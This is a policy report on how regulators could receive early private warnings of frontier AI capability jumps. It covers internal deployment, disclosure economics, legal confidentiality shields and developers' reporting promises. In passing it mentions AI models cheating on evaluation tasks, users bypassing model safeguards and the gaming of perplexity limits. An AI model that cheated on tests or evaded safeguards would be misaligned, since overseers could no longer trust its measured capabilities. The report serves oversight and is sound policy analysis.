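# How regulators can get early private signals about frontier capability jumps

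## What regulators cannot see, and the channels that could show them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. After training a model, the company spends weeks or months testing it, using it internally, adding safeguards and often giving a few partners early access before releasing it. For most of that time, hardly anyone outside the company knows what the model can do. A government that has to protect hospitals, banks or power grids would like to know about a new ability, such as breaking into computers, before the model is widely available. A private early signal is information of this kind that reaches a regulator before it is public.

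The signal's value depends on lead time, the time between the regulator learning of a capability and the model's release or first harmful use. Lead time matters because some events are very hard to undo. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips on which AI runs, but a handful can run the finished model, and its files are easy to copy. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues for keeping open the option of restraining AI development, but the point about copying holds even for readers who oppose such restraint.

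The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. It also noted that developers had no clear channels for sharing information with government.

### From training run to release

Before a company trains a new model, it has decided how many chips to use, for how long and on what data, and it usually has a forecast of the result, extrapolated from smaller models. Outsiders can see some of the hardware because, as Barnett notes, most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Developers also have reason to keep their training plans private. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About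 Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives knowledge of a coming training run as an example of sensitive business information.

During the run, the company saves partly trained versions of the model, called checkpoints. Engineers can test any of them, so this is the earliest stage at which anyone can measure a capability instead of predicting it, but outsiders can't see the checkpoints or the test results.

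Internal evaluation follows or overlaps with training. Staff run the model through benchmarks (standardised tests) in areas such as software engineering, AI research, hacking and biology. Benchmark scores are sometimes not the main evidence of what a model can do. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how Anthropic had judged whether its Opus 4.6 model could automate research jobs. It found that Opus 4.6 had already reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. A regulator who had asked only for benchmark results would have missed that survey.

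The next stage is internal deployment, the company's use of the model in its own work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how this differs from selling a product. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. The model may have permission to read the company's private code, write to experimental code and launch training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. The company learns a great deal because hundreds of skilled people are finding out daily what the model is good for. Outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them, because an internal model doesn't generate the user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from rivals that a product on the market does. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

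The length of this hidden period varies. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that wants firms to disclose such models, estimates that the best internal models of early 2026 were about two months ahead of the best public ones. It attributes the delay to ordinary engineering, since staff have to train the model to refuse harmful requests, build the infrastructure that makes it cheap enough to run, and improve it on the tasks customers care about. Some gaps have been longer. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later, and it spent six months on safety work and revision before releasing GPT-4, as *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts.

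Some models are never released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a provider may use a model internally for its whole lifetime, and the America First Policy Institute cites Safe Superintelligence, a company that has never released a model. Of the 20 participants who gave *AI Researchers' Views* a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. One participant thought that companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell a smaller one trained from it. The public would then learn little from the release about the company's best model. Twenty interviews are thin evidence for a forecast, but companies already have an incentive to keep their best models internal, and that is enough for them to do it.

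Companies increasingly give selected partners access to a model before its general release. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, for instance, lets vetted security specialists use a model before the public can. Government testers may also get the model at this stage, which is called pre-deployment access. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary arrangement under which US agencies can test powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Each partner knows how well the model handles that partner's own problems. The public may know that the model exists and occasionally learns more, as when Anthropic announced a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability before any general release.

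Public release comes last. Only now can anyone with an account try the model, and independent researchers begin to publish what they find.

### Why public evidence of a jump comes late

A capability jump is a new model's marked gain over earlier ones on tasks that matter for public safety, such as finding software flaws or doing AI research. Nearly every new model is better than the last, so regulators need a baseline to judge whether a gain is marked. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On that trend, a model released two months after the previous leader should score two or three points higher. A gain of ten points in that time would clearly be a jump. But the index averages over many subjects, so a model could stay on the trend line while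 improving sharply in hacking alone. Regulators therefore need a baseline for each dangerous skill as well as the general one.

Public indices cannot give early warning because they date a model by its release. Epoch AI dates o3 to 16 April 2025, about four months after OpenAI announced the model and even longer after its staff began using it. Release notes come out at the same time as the model, and the company chooses what goes into them. They also describe the version on sale, which has safeguards on and may be less capable than the one staff use.

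There may also be no good public test for the skill in question. Companies' models learn from widely circulated test questions, and their scores then overstate what they can do. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale AI's head of policy gave this as a reason for governments to have their own tests. Scale sells such tests, so it has an interest in the argument. The company and the US government's model-testing centre announced their partnership in February 2025. Its first product, a set of 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, appeared twenty months later, in October 2026, which is longer than many models stay in use.

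A regulator who first hears of a jump on release day has little time to act before a comparable model is free to download. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. During that gap, the developer can still cut off a customer or tighten a safeguard, but nobody can do either with a model that people have already downloaded.

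### Four tests for a channel

The channels in use, or borrowed from other industries, differ a good deal, and four tests make it possible to compare them.

A warning is timely if it leaves enough time to respond. If a government needs six weeks to get hospitals to patch their software, a warning three weeks before a model's release is too late. Reports on a fixed schedule can miss this window. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, large developers must submit a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. If a developer uses a model internally for about two months before releasing it, both the first internal use and the release could fall between two summaries.

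Honesty concerns whether the firm could shade the truth and whether anyone would find out. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outside party can check its account. But they think the incentive to mislead is weak, because the developer must also publish a safety framework, and regulators can hold it to that written record if its claims turn out to be wrong. This seems too optimistic for early signals, which should reach regulators before something goes wrong, because the record only helps them hold the developer to account afterward.

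A signal is informative if hearing it would change what the regulator believes. "Our next model is much better" is uninformative because developers can say it of every model. Charnock and colleagues propose asking how a firm's internal models differ from its public ones in particular fields, for example whether there has been a step change in offensive hacking. The answer would differ between an ordinary month and an alarming one, and this is one of the four disclosures they would ask for first. Earlier signals are often less informative. A forecast made before training comes earliest and is the vaguest. Once staff have used a finished model for a month, the developer can make firm statements about it, but the regulator has less time to respond.

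The last test is whether the regulator can act. "Regulator" here means any public body that needs the warning, and the two best-known recipients are not regulators in the legal sense. AISI tests models before and after release, but the AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, described itself as a secondary check and left release decisions to the developers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was recently renamed CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks as voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations and help with voluntary standards. Neither body can order a company to delay a release, so their findings are useful only if they reach someone who can patch systems, warn hospitals or issue an order.

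Money and staff also matter. The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and had no permanent head in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Regulators can have the legal power to restrict models and still struggle to use it well if they don't know what labs are developing. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two models it had already released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, reportedly after learning that users could bypass their safeguards. The America First Policy Institute cites reports that a successor finished training later that month, with no controls on it.

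### Volunteered, required and found

A firm can volunteer a signal, the law can require the firm to give it, or the regulator can find it without relying on the firm's account. The difference matters most when the news is bad for the firm.

Three channels depend on the firm's goodwill. The first is a contact survey, which regularly asks many firms a structured set of questions and reports their answers without names. The best-known example is the Federal Reserve's Beige Book, a summary of business conditions drawn from conversations with local firms. The Fed publishes the summary but keeps each contact's answers private, so an AI regulator that copied it would find the early signal in the unpublished answers. The second is a pre-submission meeting, in which a firm asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for advice before applying to market a product. The agency learns of the product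 early because the firm wants that advice. The third is government testing before release, in which AISI or CAISI runs its own experiments on the model, so the result is much harder for the firm to distort than a written answer.

Firms can withdraw access that they give voluntarily. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September 2026 that AISI would not get new models from either company. It was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month.

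Bank examination and mandatory reporting by AI developers are two channels that rest on legal duty. Bank examiners have standing access to a bank's records and staff, and the law bars both sides from freely disclosing what the examiners learn or write, known as confidential supervisory information. Bankers can therefore speak with less fear of a leak, and examiners can check what they hear. Frontier AI laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice, require reports instead. Under the two state laws, as Kwon and Casper read them in January 2026, developers send confidential risk summaries without the underlying test data, and neither law provides for independent verification.

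The remaining channel bypasses the company's official account and relies on employees who report what they have seen and outside evaluators who examine the models and records. Evaluators usually still need the company to give them access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and much non-public information. The companies could redact what they liked and, until they had approved the use of their non-public information in the report, could withdraw without any public notice.

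Regulators need to be able to find out about new models independently, because legal powers can be useless otherwise. A bill before the US Congress in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have let officials demand code, data and the models themselves. Kwon and Casper point out that officials would first have to know which company to ask, and they would have no reason to ask anyone if only the maker was using the model.

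## Why a firm would warn its regulator, and when it would stay quiet

Nearly every channel relies at some point on a firm's own account of its model. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when such accounts are worth believing, mostly with company managers and investors in mind, and most of their work falls under two theories. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates them by what the speaker can do. In cheap talk, the speaker can lie freely, because making a statement carries no direct penalty and the listener can't check it. In verifiable disclosure, the speaker can withhold evidence but can't fake it. An executive's phone call telling an official that the next model is "somewhat better at hacking" is cheap talk. Logs of tests that the official's staff can rerun are much closer to verifiable disclosure.

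### When the regulator can't check the claim

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the standard model of cheap talk, in which an informed sender messages a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Here the sender is a frontier developer and the receiver is a regulator. Suppose that a new AI model's danger is a number between 0 and 1, that every value is equally likely, and that only the firm knows the true value. The regulator wants its reaction to equal the danger. The firm wants some reaction too, since a disaster would hurt it, but it wants one that is weaker by a fixed amount, b. If the danger is 0.6 and b is 0.1, the regulator wants a reaction of 0.6 and the firm wants 0.5. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the reaction it wanted and the one it got.

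Exact honesty can't last in this setting. If the regulator took every number at face value, the firm at 0.6 would report 0.5. The regulator would learn to add 0.1, the firm would shade its report by another 0.1, and before long the numbers would mean nothing. Vague messages can remain informative because a firm with only two words to choose from can't shade its report slightly and must either tell the truth or tell a large lie.

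Suppose the firm says "low" when the danger is below some split, s, and "high" when it is above. On hearing "low", the regulator knows only that the danger lies between 0 and s, so it reacts at the midpoint, s/2. On hearing "high", it reacts at (1 + s)/2. For the firm to have no reason to lie, a firm exactly at the split must like the two reactions equally. That firm wants a reaction of s − b, which must therefore lie halfway between them:

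s − b = ½ × [s/2 + (1 + s)/2] = s/2 + ¼

Solving for s gives s = ½ + 2b, so when b is 0.1, the split is at 0.7. The regulator responds to "low" with a reaction of 0.35 and to "high" with 0.85. A firm at 0.7 would like a reaction of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both. Firms below the split prefer the reaction to "low" and firms above it prefer the reaction to "high", so firms on both sides report truthfully.

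The same reasoning covers longer lists of messages. Dean (2017) works through the algebra in *Cheap Talk*. Here, each band of danger has to be narrower than the band below it by 4b. When b is 0.1, a third band would need a negative width, so at most two messages can be credible. When b is 0.05, three can be, with splits at about 0.53 and 0.87. When b reaches 0.25, the split between two messages is at 1, so no firm ever says "high" and the regulator learns nothing. The regulator's typical error (root mean square) is 0.29 with no information, 0.18 when b is 0.1 and 0.13 when b is 0.05.

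The widest band is at the safe end of the scale, which makes early warning difficult. When b is 0.1, a firm reports "low" for a model at 0.1 and again for its next model at 0.65. The regulator misses a jump of more than half the scale and learns of the trend only once the danger is severe.

A more detailed questionnaire wouldn't help, because the conflict of interest sets the number of usable messages. Dean points out that the words are arbitrary and that the names of football teams would work equally well. A small conflict doesn't guarantee communication either, because there is always another stable outcome, known as babbling, in which the sender talks at random and the receiver ignores the messages.

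A firm may also want a stronger reaction than the regulator does, perhaps because it hopes for rules that burden smaller rivals or wants investors to hear how powerful its model is. A bias of 0.1 in that direction moves the split to 0.3, so the firm's reports are now more precise at the safe end. A regulator who doesn't know which way a firm is biased will struggle to interpret either message.

These numbers are not estimates. Nobody has measured b for a real developer, and the model covers a single conversation, whereas a developer and its regulator deal with each other for years. But the model does suggest that a regulator relying on unchecked statements should focus on narrowing the conflict of interest.

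### When the firm can show proof or stay silent

Suppose the firm has test results that it can show or keep back but can't alter, and that it wants to look as safe as possible. At first, only firms with a danger below 0.1 show their results. The regulator can then infer that a silent firm's danger is between 0.1 and 1, or 0.55 on average. Any firm below 0.55, such as one at 0.3, would now look safer if it showed its results. Once all of those firms do, the average for silent firms rises to 0.775, so the firms below that disclose as well. This continues until every firm except the most dangerous one has disclosed.

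Economists call this unravelling. The lecture notes *Disclosure models* (2025) credit it to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom. In the sales example from Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds about a product is unfavourable. If the result held for frontier AI, regulators would hardly need reporting laws, because they could ask each developer for its hacking results and treat a refusal as the worst possible answer.

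This conclusion holds only if the regulator knows that the firm always has results to disclose, and if disclosing them has no downside for the firm. Both conditions often fail.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when a firm might have no results to disclose. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or is hiding something, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out the general condition for staying silent, which is easy to solve when danger is uniformly distributed.

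Let q be the probability, in the regulator's eyes, that the firm has results, and let h be the share of results, counting from the worst, that firms hide. The silent group then contains the firms without results, whose danger averages 0.5, and the firms that are hiding something, whose danger averages 1 − h/2. A firm right at the threshold has a danger of 1 − h. It must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so its own danger has to equal the average for the silent group:

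1 − h = [(1 − q) × ½ + q × h × (1 − h/2)] / [(1 − q) + q × h]

The solution is h = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q, which gives these values:

| Regulator's belief that the firm has results | Share of results hidden, from the worst down | Danger the regulator infers from silence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 0.59 |
| 80% | 31% | 0.69 |
| 95% | 18% | 0.82 |
| 99% | 9% | 0.91 |

Firms can hide a lot of bad news when the regulator has a little doubt that results exist. If the regulator is 80% sure they exist, a firm whose results show a danger of 0.95 can stay silent and face the reaction suited to a danger of 0.69. Even if the regulator is 99% sure, firms can hide the worst eleventh of results, which are the ones the regulator most needs.

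Few officials would doubt that a leading developer has tested its new model for something, but they may not know whether it has tested a particular checkpoint for a particular skill by a given date. A regulator who doesn't know that an internal model exists can't infer anything from the company's silence about it. Knowing when tests take place is therefore valuable, even before anyone sees a result.

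Unravelling can also fail because disclosure is costly. It takes staff time and may leak useful details to rivals. If disclosing costs a firm as much as looking more dangerous by an amount c, then in the uniform case firms hide the worst 2c of results. At a cost of 0.1, they hide the worst 20%, and halving the cost halves the hidden share. Smith cites studies in which companies redacted contracts they had to file with the US securities regulator, and in which managers refused to answer investors' questions about amounts, places and dates, the sort of detail an AI regulator would also want.

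Smith reports that managers volunteer bad news more often than these models can explain, and suggests that they may want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits if they delay. That evidence comes from listed companies, whose shareholders can sue. A regulator that relies on private warnings has no similar threat to use against firms that stay quiet unless a law provides one.

### Why a firm might prefer not to test

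If ignorance is a good excuse for silence, a firm may prefer not to know how dangerous its system is. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, asks why anyone would acquire information they mean to withhold, since studying the problem in less detail leads to the same outcome and costs less. In the cheap-talk example with b at 0.1, the firm only tells the regulator whether the danger is above or below 0.7, so it would gain nothing in that conversation by paying for a more precise test.

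When test results are verifiable, a firm's choice depends on whether it can hide them. In the 80% case, a firm that tests, shows good results and hides bad ones appears to the regulator to have a danger of 0.45 on average. If the firm never tests, the regulator treats its danger as 0.69. The firm therefore benefits from testing as long as testing is cheap and it can safely hide bad results.

A duty to report known results changes what silence means. A silent firm that complies hasn't tested its model, so the regulator assumes average danger, 0.5. A firm that already suspects its model is at 0.8 would therefore gain by not testing. The threat of a leak or a lawsuit has a similar effect, because a bad result on file is a liability, while an unrun test is a smaller one or none at all. A regulator that notices this will start to treat untested models as more dangerous than average, but firms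 also skip tests for innocent reasons, such as a lack of time or of any good method. The regulator can't be sure why a test is missing, just as it couldn't be sure before whether a silent firm was hiding a result. A law that requires firms to report known results should therefore also require them to test.

A developer can stay ignorant of only some of its models' capabilities. It sells them partly on their skill at software engineering and research, so it will measure those skills whatever the law requires. It has much less commercial reason to measure how much they help with biological weapons. Firms can also hold knowledge informally as staff opinions, like those Anthropic collected on Opus 4.6, which are harder for an outsider to check than test scores.

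### Leniency, and the fear that candour brings new rules

Law enforcement can partly overcome silence by reducing the fine for people who report their own violations. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the economics in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a violation carries a fine of $1 million and the authorities catch one violator in five. Keeping quiet then costs $200,000 on average. If the fine for those who confess is slightly lower than that, violators will confess. Deterrence hardly changes, because a violation still costs about $200,000, and investigators no longer have to chase the people who came forward.

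The lower the chance of getting caught, the larger the discount for confessing has to be. SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which is less than a developer with revenue of $500 million a year takes in each day. If the authorities catch one violator in fifty, the fine for confessing must be under $20,000, which deters very little. So leniency needs a credible threat of discovery. A legal duty to disclose doesn't provide one by itself. Dye (2013) assumes in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* that firms under such a duty, with penalties for breaking it, still weigh costs and benefits before deciding whether to comply.

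A capability jump also isn't an offence, so there is often no penalty to reduce. The firm fears that officials might use its warning as evidence for delaying the release, demanding costly safeguards or writing a new rule for the whole industry. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how quickly a government can act on unwelcome information, whoever supplies it.

A regulator can promise not to use a warning against the firm that gave it, but the promise is hard to keep because officials change and can't bind Congress. A complete promise would also defeat the purpose, since the regulator wants the warning so it can act on it. It can more plausibly promise that a report won't bring a fine for the matter reported, and that its first response will be to help defenders. It can also send the report to a body other than the one that punishes firms. American pilots have been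 able to report their own mistakes to NASA since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot files within ten days. The same separation seems possible for AI. It would protect a developer from punishment for a late test or a missed report, but not from a new rule if its warning showed that one was needed.

### Why firms cooperate anyway

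Firms do bring governments bad news, for reasons that vary in how well they hold up when the news is very bad.

The most dependable reason for a firm to warn its regulator is that it needs the regulator's permission. A drug company must eventually satisfy the FDA, so it has reason to raise a problem before it pays for a trial that the agency will reject. American AI developers need no general licence to release a model, so their regulators mostly lack this leverage.

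A firm may share information with the government to get useful advice, even when it doesn't need permission. Intelligence agencies know which software flaws hostile states are exploiting, and a developer can't buy that knowledge. To get good advice, the developer must describe its model fairly accurately, and during that conversation the two sides want nearly the same thing. But the firm chooses the subject and may ask only about problems it wants help with.

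A developer that sells to defence or health departments also has a reason to warn government, because it won't want to surprise an important customer. But sellers like to make their products look good, and officials who depend on one supplier may be slow to act on its bad news.

A legal duty to warn applies even when the firm would rather say nothing. But it covers only what the law describes, and it works only if the penalties matter to the firm.

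Reputation may matter more in AI than in slower industries because developers release models often, and after each release the regulator can compare what the firm said in private with what the model does. A firm that expects to need the regulator's trust later has a reason to be honest now. This incentive is weakest when a single model is so valuable that the firm would sacrifice its reputation to release it, which could happen after a very large capability jump.

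Some firms talk to regulators because they hope to shape the rules. Officials can learn from the frequent contact this produces, but the firm has a reason to slant what it says. For example, it might stress the dangers that its own safeguards already handle. Officials should find such a firm most believable when what it tells them weakens the case for the rule it is lobbying for.

The remaining reason to warn a regulator is that it will protect the firm's secrets, and the other reasons partly depend on this one. A warning about an unreleased model can reveal a training method, a release date or a weakness in the safeguards. If the firm expects rivals or journalists to get hold of the warning, disclosure becomes riskier and the firm withholds more of its worst results. Some firms may also prefer to report early to a body that must keep the information secret, so that officials don't first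 hear of the model from someone with no such duty.

### Legal shields for information that firms volunteer

In the United States, anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), so a firm is likely to ask first whether its warning will become public. Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government. For decades, when a firm had to submit information, most courts protected it only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or to make such information harder for the government to obtain.

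The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm requirement in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019). Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the information would lose its protection without that assurance. An AI regulator would therefore be safest giving the assurance in writing before the firm discloses anything.

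Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold a record but doesn't require it to, although the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without legal authority. Since 2016, agencies have also generally had to foresee some harm from release before withholding a record. The exemption applies only to public requests, so it doesn't stop Congress from demanding the record or another agency from acting on it.

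The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 gives stronger protection to a narrower class of information. It covers what firms voluntarily tell the Department of Homeland Security about the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, if they ask for the protection and don't normally make the information public. The department can't release this information under FOIA. If the firm submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the firm's written consent. An official who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year.

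A finding that an unreleased model can break into a water company's control system would probably qualify, but a finding that it can speed up AI research probably wouldn't. The Act also protects only what a firm sends to Homeland Security. The American model-testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, so a developer that warned only the centre couldn't count on protection. The Act also doesn't cover information that Homeland Security has used its legal powers to compel.

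Congress wrote the broadest of these protections for cyber threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a threat with the federal government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that the shared information is exempt from FOIA and that sharing it doesn't waive a firm's legal privileges, such as the secrecy of its lawyers' advice. The Act also limits how regulators may use the information, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* notes. This limit addresses the fear that candour brings new rules, though the Act does let shared information inform cybersecurity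 regulations.

The Act may expire this month. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse and renewed it for short periods. A stopgap funding bill in September 2026 moved the end date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include limits on government pressure over online speech. Thirty-five business groups told Congress in a letter that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed, which makes fast sharing more urgent (Starks, 2026).

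A lapse wouldn't make sharing illegal. After the 2025 expiry, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained that information shared before then kept its protection but new exchanges had none. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that established members had hardly changed their behaviour, but that the uncertainty might have put off newcomers. This matters for AI because many of the exchanges a regulator wants would be new.

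It's also unclear how much of a capability warning the 2015 Act covers. A list of software flaws that an unreleased model has found looks like the kind of threat information Congress had in mind, but a statement that the model finds flaws ten times faster than the last one fits less clearly. Daniel thinks the present definitions could stretch to cover much of what AI requires, but he wants Congress to update them, for instance to include distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a rival model's outputs.

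These are general shields. Bank examination, FDA meetings and reports under SB 53 each have secrecy rules of their own.

### What developers have promised to tell governments

Many developers have written down what they would tell a government. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a company commits to sharing information with its peers and government. Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90%. Amazon scored 75%, Google DeepMind 50% and OpenAI 10%, and seven of the twelve scored 25% or less.

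Companies scored high when they named both the information they would share and who would receive it. Anthropic said it would notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than its AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) standard. A regulator could use that promise because it depends on a decision the company has to make anyway. G42 promised the UAE government more detail than it would give its industry partners.

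Google DeepMind's promise is weaker. It aims to share information with "appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches one of its capability thresholds and also poses a "material risk to overall public safety". The company judges whether the model meets both conditions, and it doesn't name the authorities. OpenAI mentions working with governments but doesn't specify what it would tell them. It does promise to publish test results for major deployments, but they come out with the release, which is too late for a private early signal. Stelling and colleagues found no commitment from OpenAI to alert anyone outside the company if a model reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework.

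Companies can also rewrite their promises. In February 2025, xAI's framework committed the company to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies. By August the wording was "we may notify", one of several places where "may" had replaced "would". Anthropic's promise about ASL-2 comes from an older design of its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the substantially different version the company released on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. Officials who rely on such promises have to keep checking whether the company has changed them.

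The scores measure wording, and Stelling and colleagues warn that firms' practice may be better or worse. Anthropic and OpenAI scored at opposite ends of the scale on information sharing, yet according to the September 2026 reports, both were withholding new models from AISI.

SB 53 now lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. The risk of a fine makes a definite promise more believable, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of "will" where the law allows.

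## Choosing what to ask for and how early

The developers whose promises scored well had specified what information they would share and with whom. A regulator setting up a channel has to decide the same things for every firm, starting with which measurements to ask for and at what stage of a model's development.

Charnock and colleagues offer a starting list of fifteen questions in four groups: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The questions about capabilities and usage are more useful for detecting a capability jump. Those about safety mitigations and governance mostly concern how well a firm controls its models, so the answers could stay the same while a model became far more dangerous.

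### Planned computing power

The earliest number a regulator can get is the amount of computing a developer plans to use, because the company must reserve chips before training starts. For years this number also predicted capability well, because models gained most of their ability in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text, and more computing produced better models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws on this assumption just as companies were turning to other ways of improving models, such as letting them reason for longer before answering.

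The amount of computing needed for a given ability also keeps falling, by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year according to estimates Barnett cites. A year from now, a developer could therefore match today's best model with between a third and a sixtieth of the computing, and a computing threshold written into law today would not cover the new model. The developer's forecast of what a planned model will do stays useful for longer than the number of chips, though it is easier to slant.

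### Perplexity

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measurement that companies can take throughout pretraining. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The model's loss is the average of −ln p over text it hasn't seen before, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower values of both are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were choosing at random among eight equally likely tokens.

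Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", that they wouldn't cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. The plan was meant to slow development, but perplexity could also serve as an early signal. Pachocki published a graph of OpenAI's own figures, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the company's next internal model. Anyone who read the graph could learn that a stronger model was coming.

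The graph also misses capability gains made after pretraining, which can be large. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity despite coming out almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress between them came after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, so a regulator who watched only perplexity would have missed the improvement. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and training rewards success.

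Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit would encourage companies to get more out of that stage. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's argument, companies could also spend the waiting time developing better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the measure. In their deliberately crude example, a model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing it, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable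 it is otherwise. They still favour the proposal, with a third party to judge compliance and technical auditors to look for tricks.

These objections count for less when a regulator only wants a report. A firm has less reason to manipulate its loss figure if it merely has to disclose it than if reaching a certain loss would force it to stop training. Private reporting also reduces a drawback that Pachocki acknowledged, that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress. Companies use different data and split text into tokens differently, so their scores aren't comparable, but a regulator can still compare each company's new model with its previous ones on a fixed sample of text. The harder problem is that nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which loss. A regulator that sees a sudden fall in loss can expect a better model, but somebody still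 has to test for specific abilities, such as whether the model can hack into a water utility.

### Test results and the gap to public models

Companies can run such tests on checkpoints, but testing takes time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation of about 1,000 runs, six for each task. The runs should take a day, but in practice the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repair and reviewers have to check whether the model cheated. A regulator should therefore expect even a prompt result to describe the model as it was a week or two earlier. If the checkpoint predates reinforcement learning, the result may also badly understate what the finished model can do.

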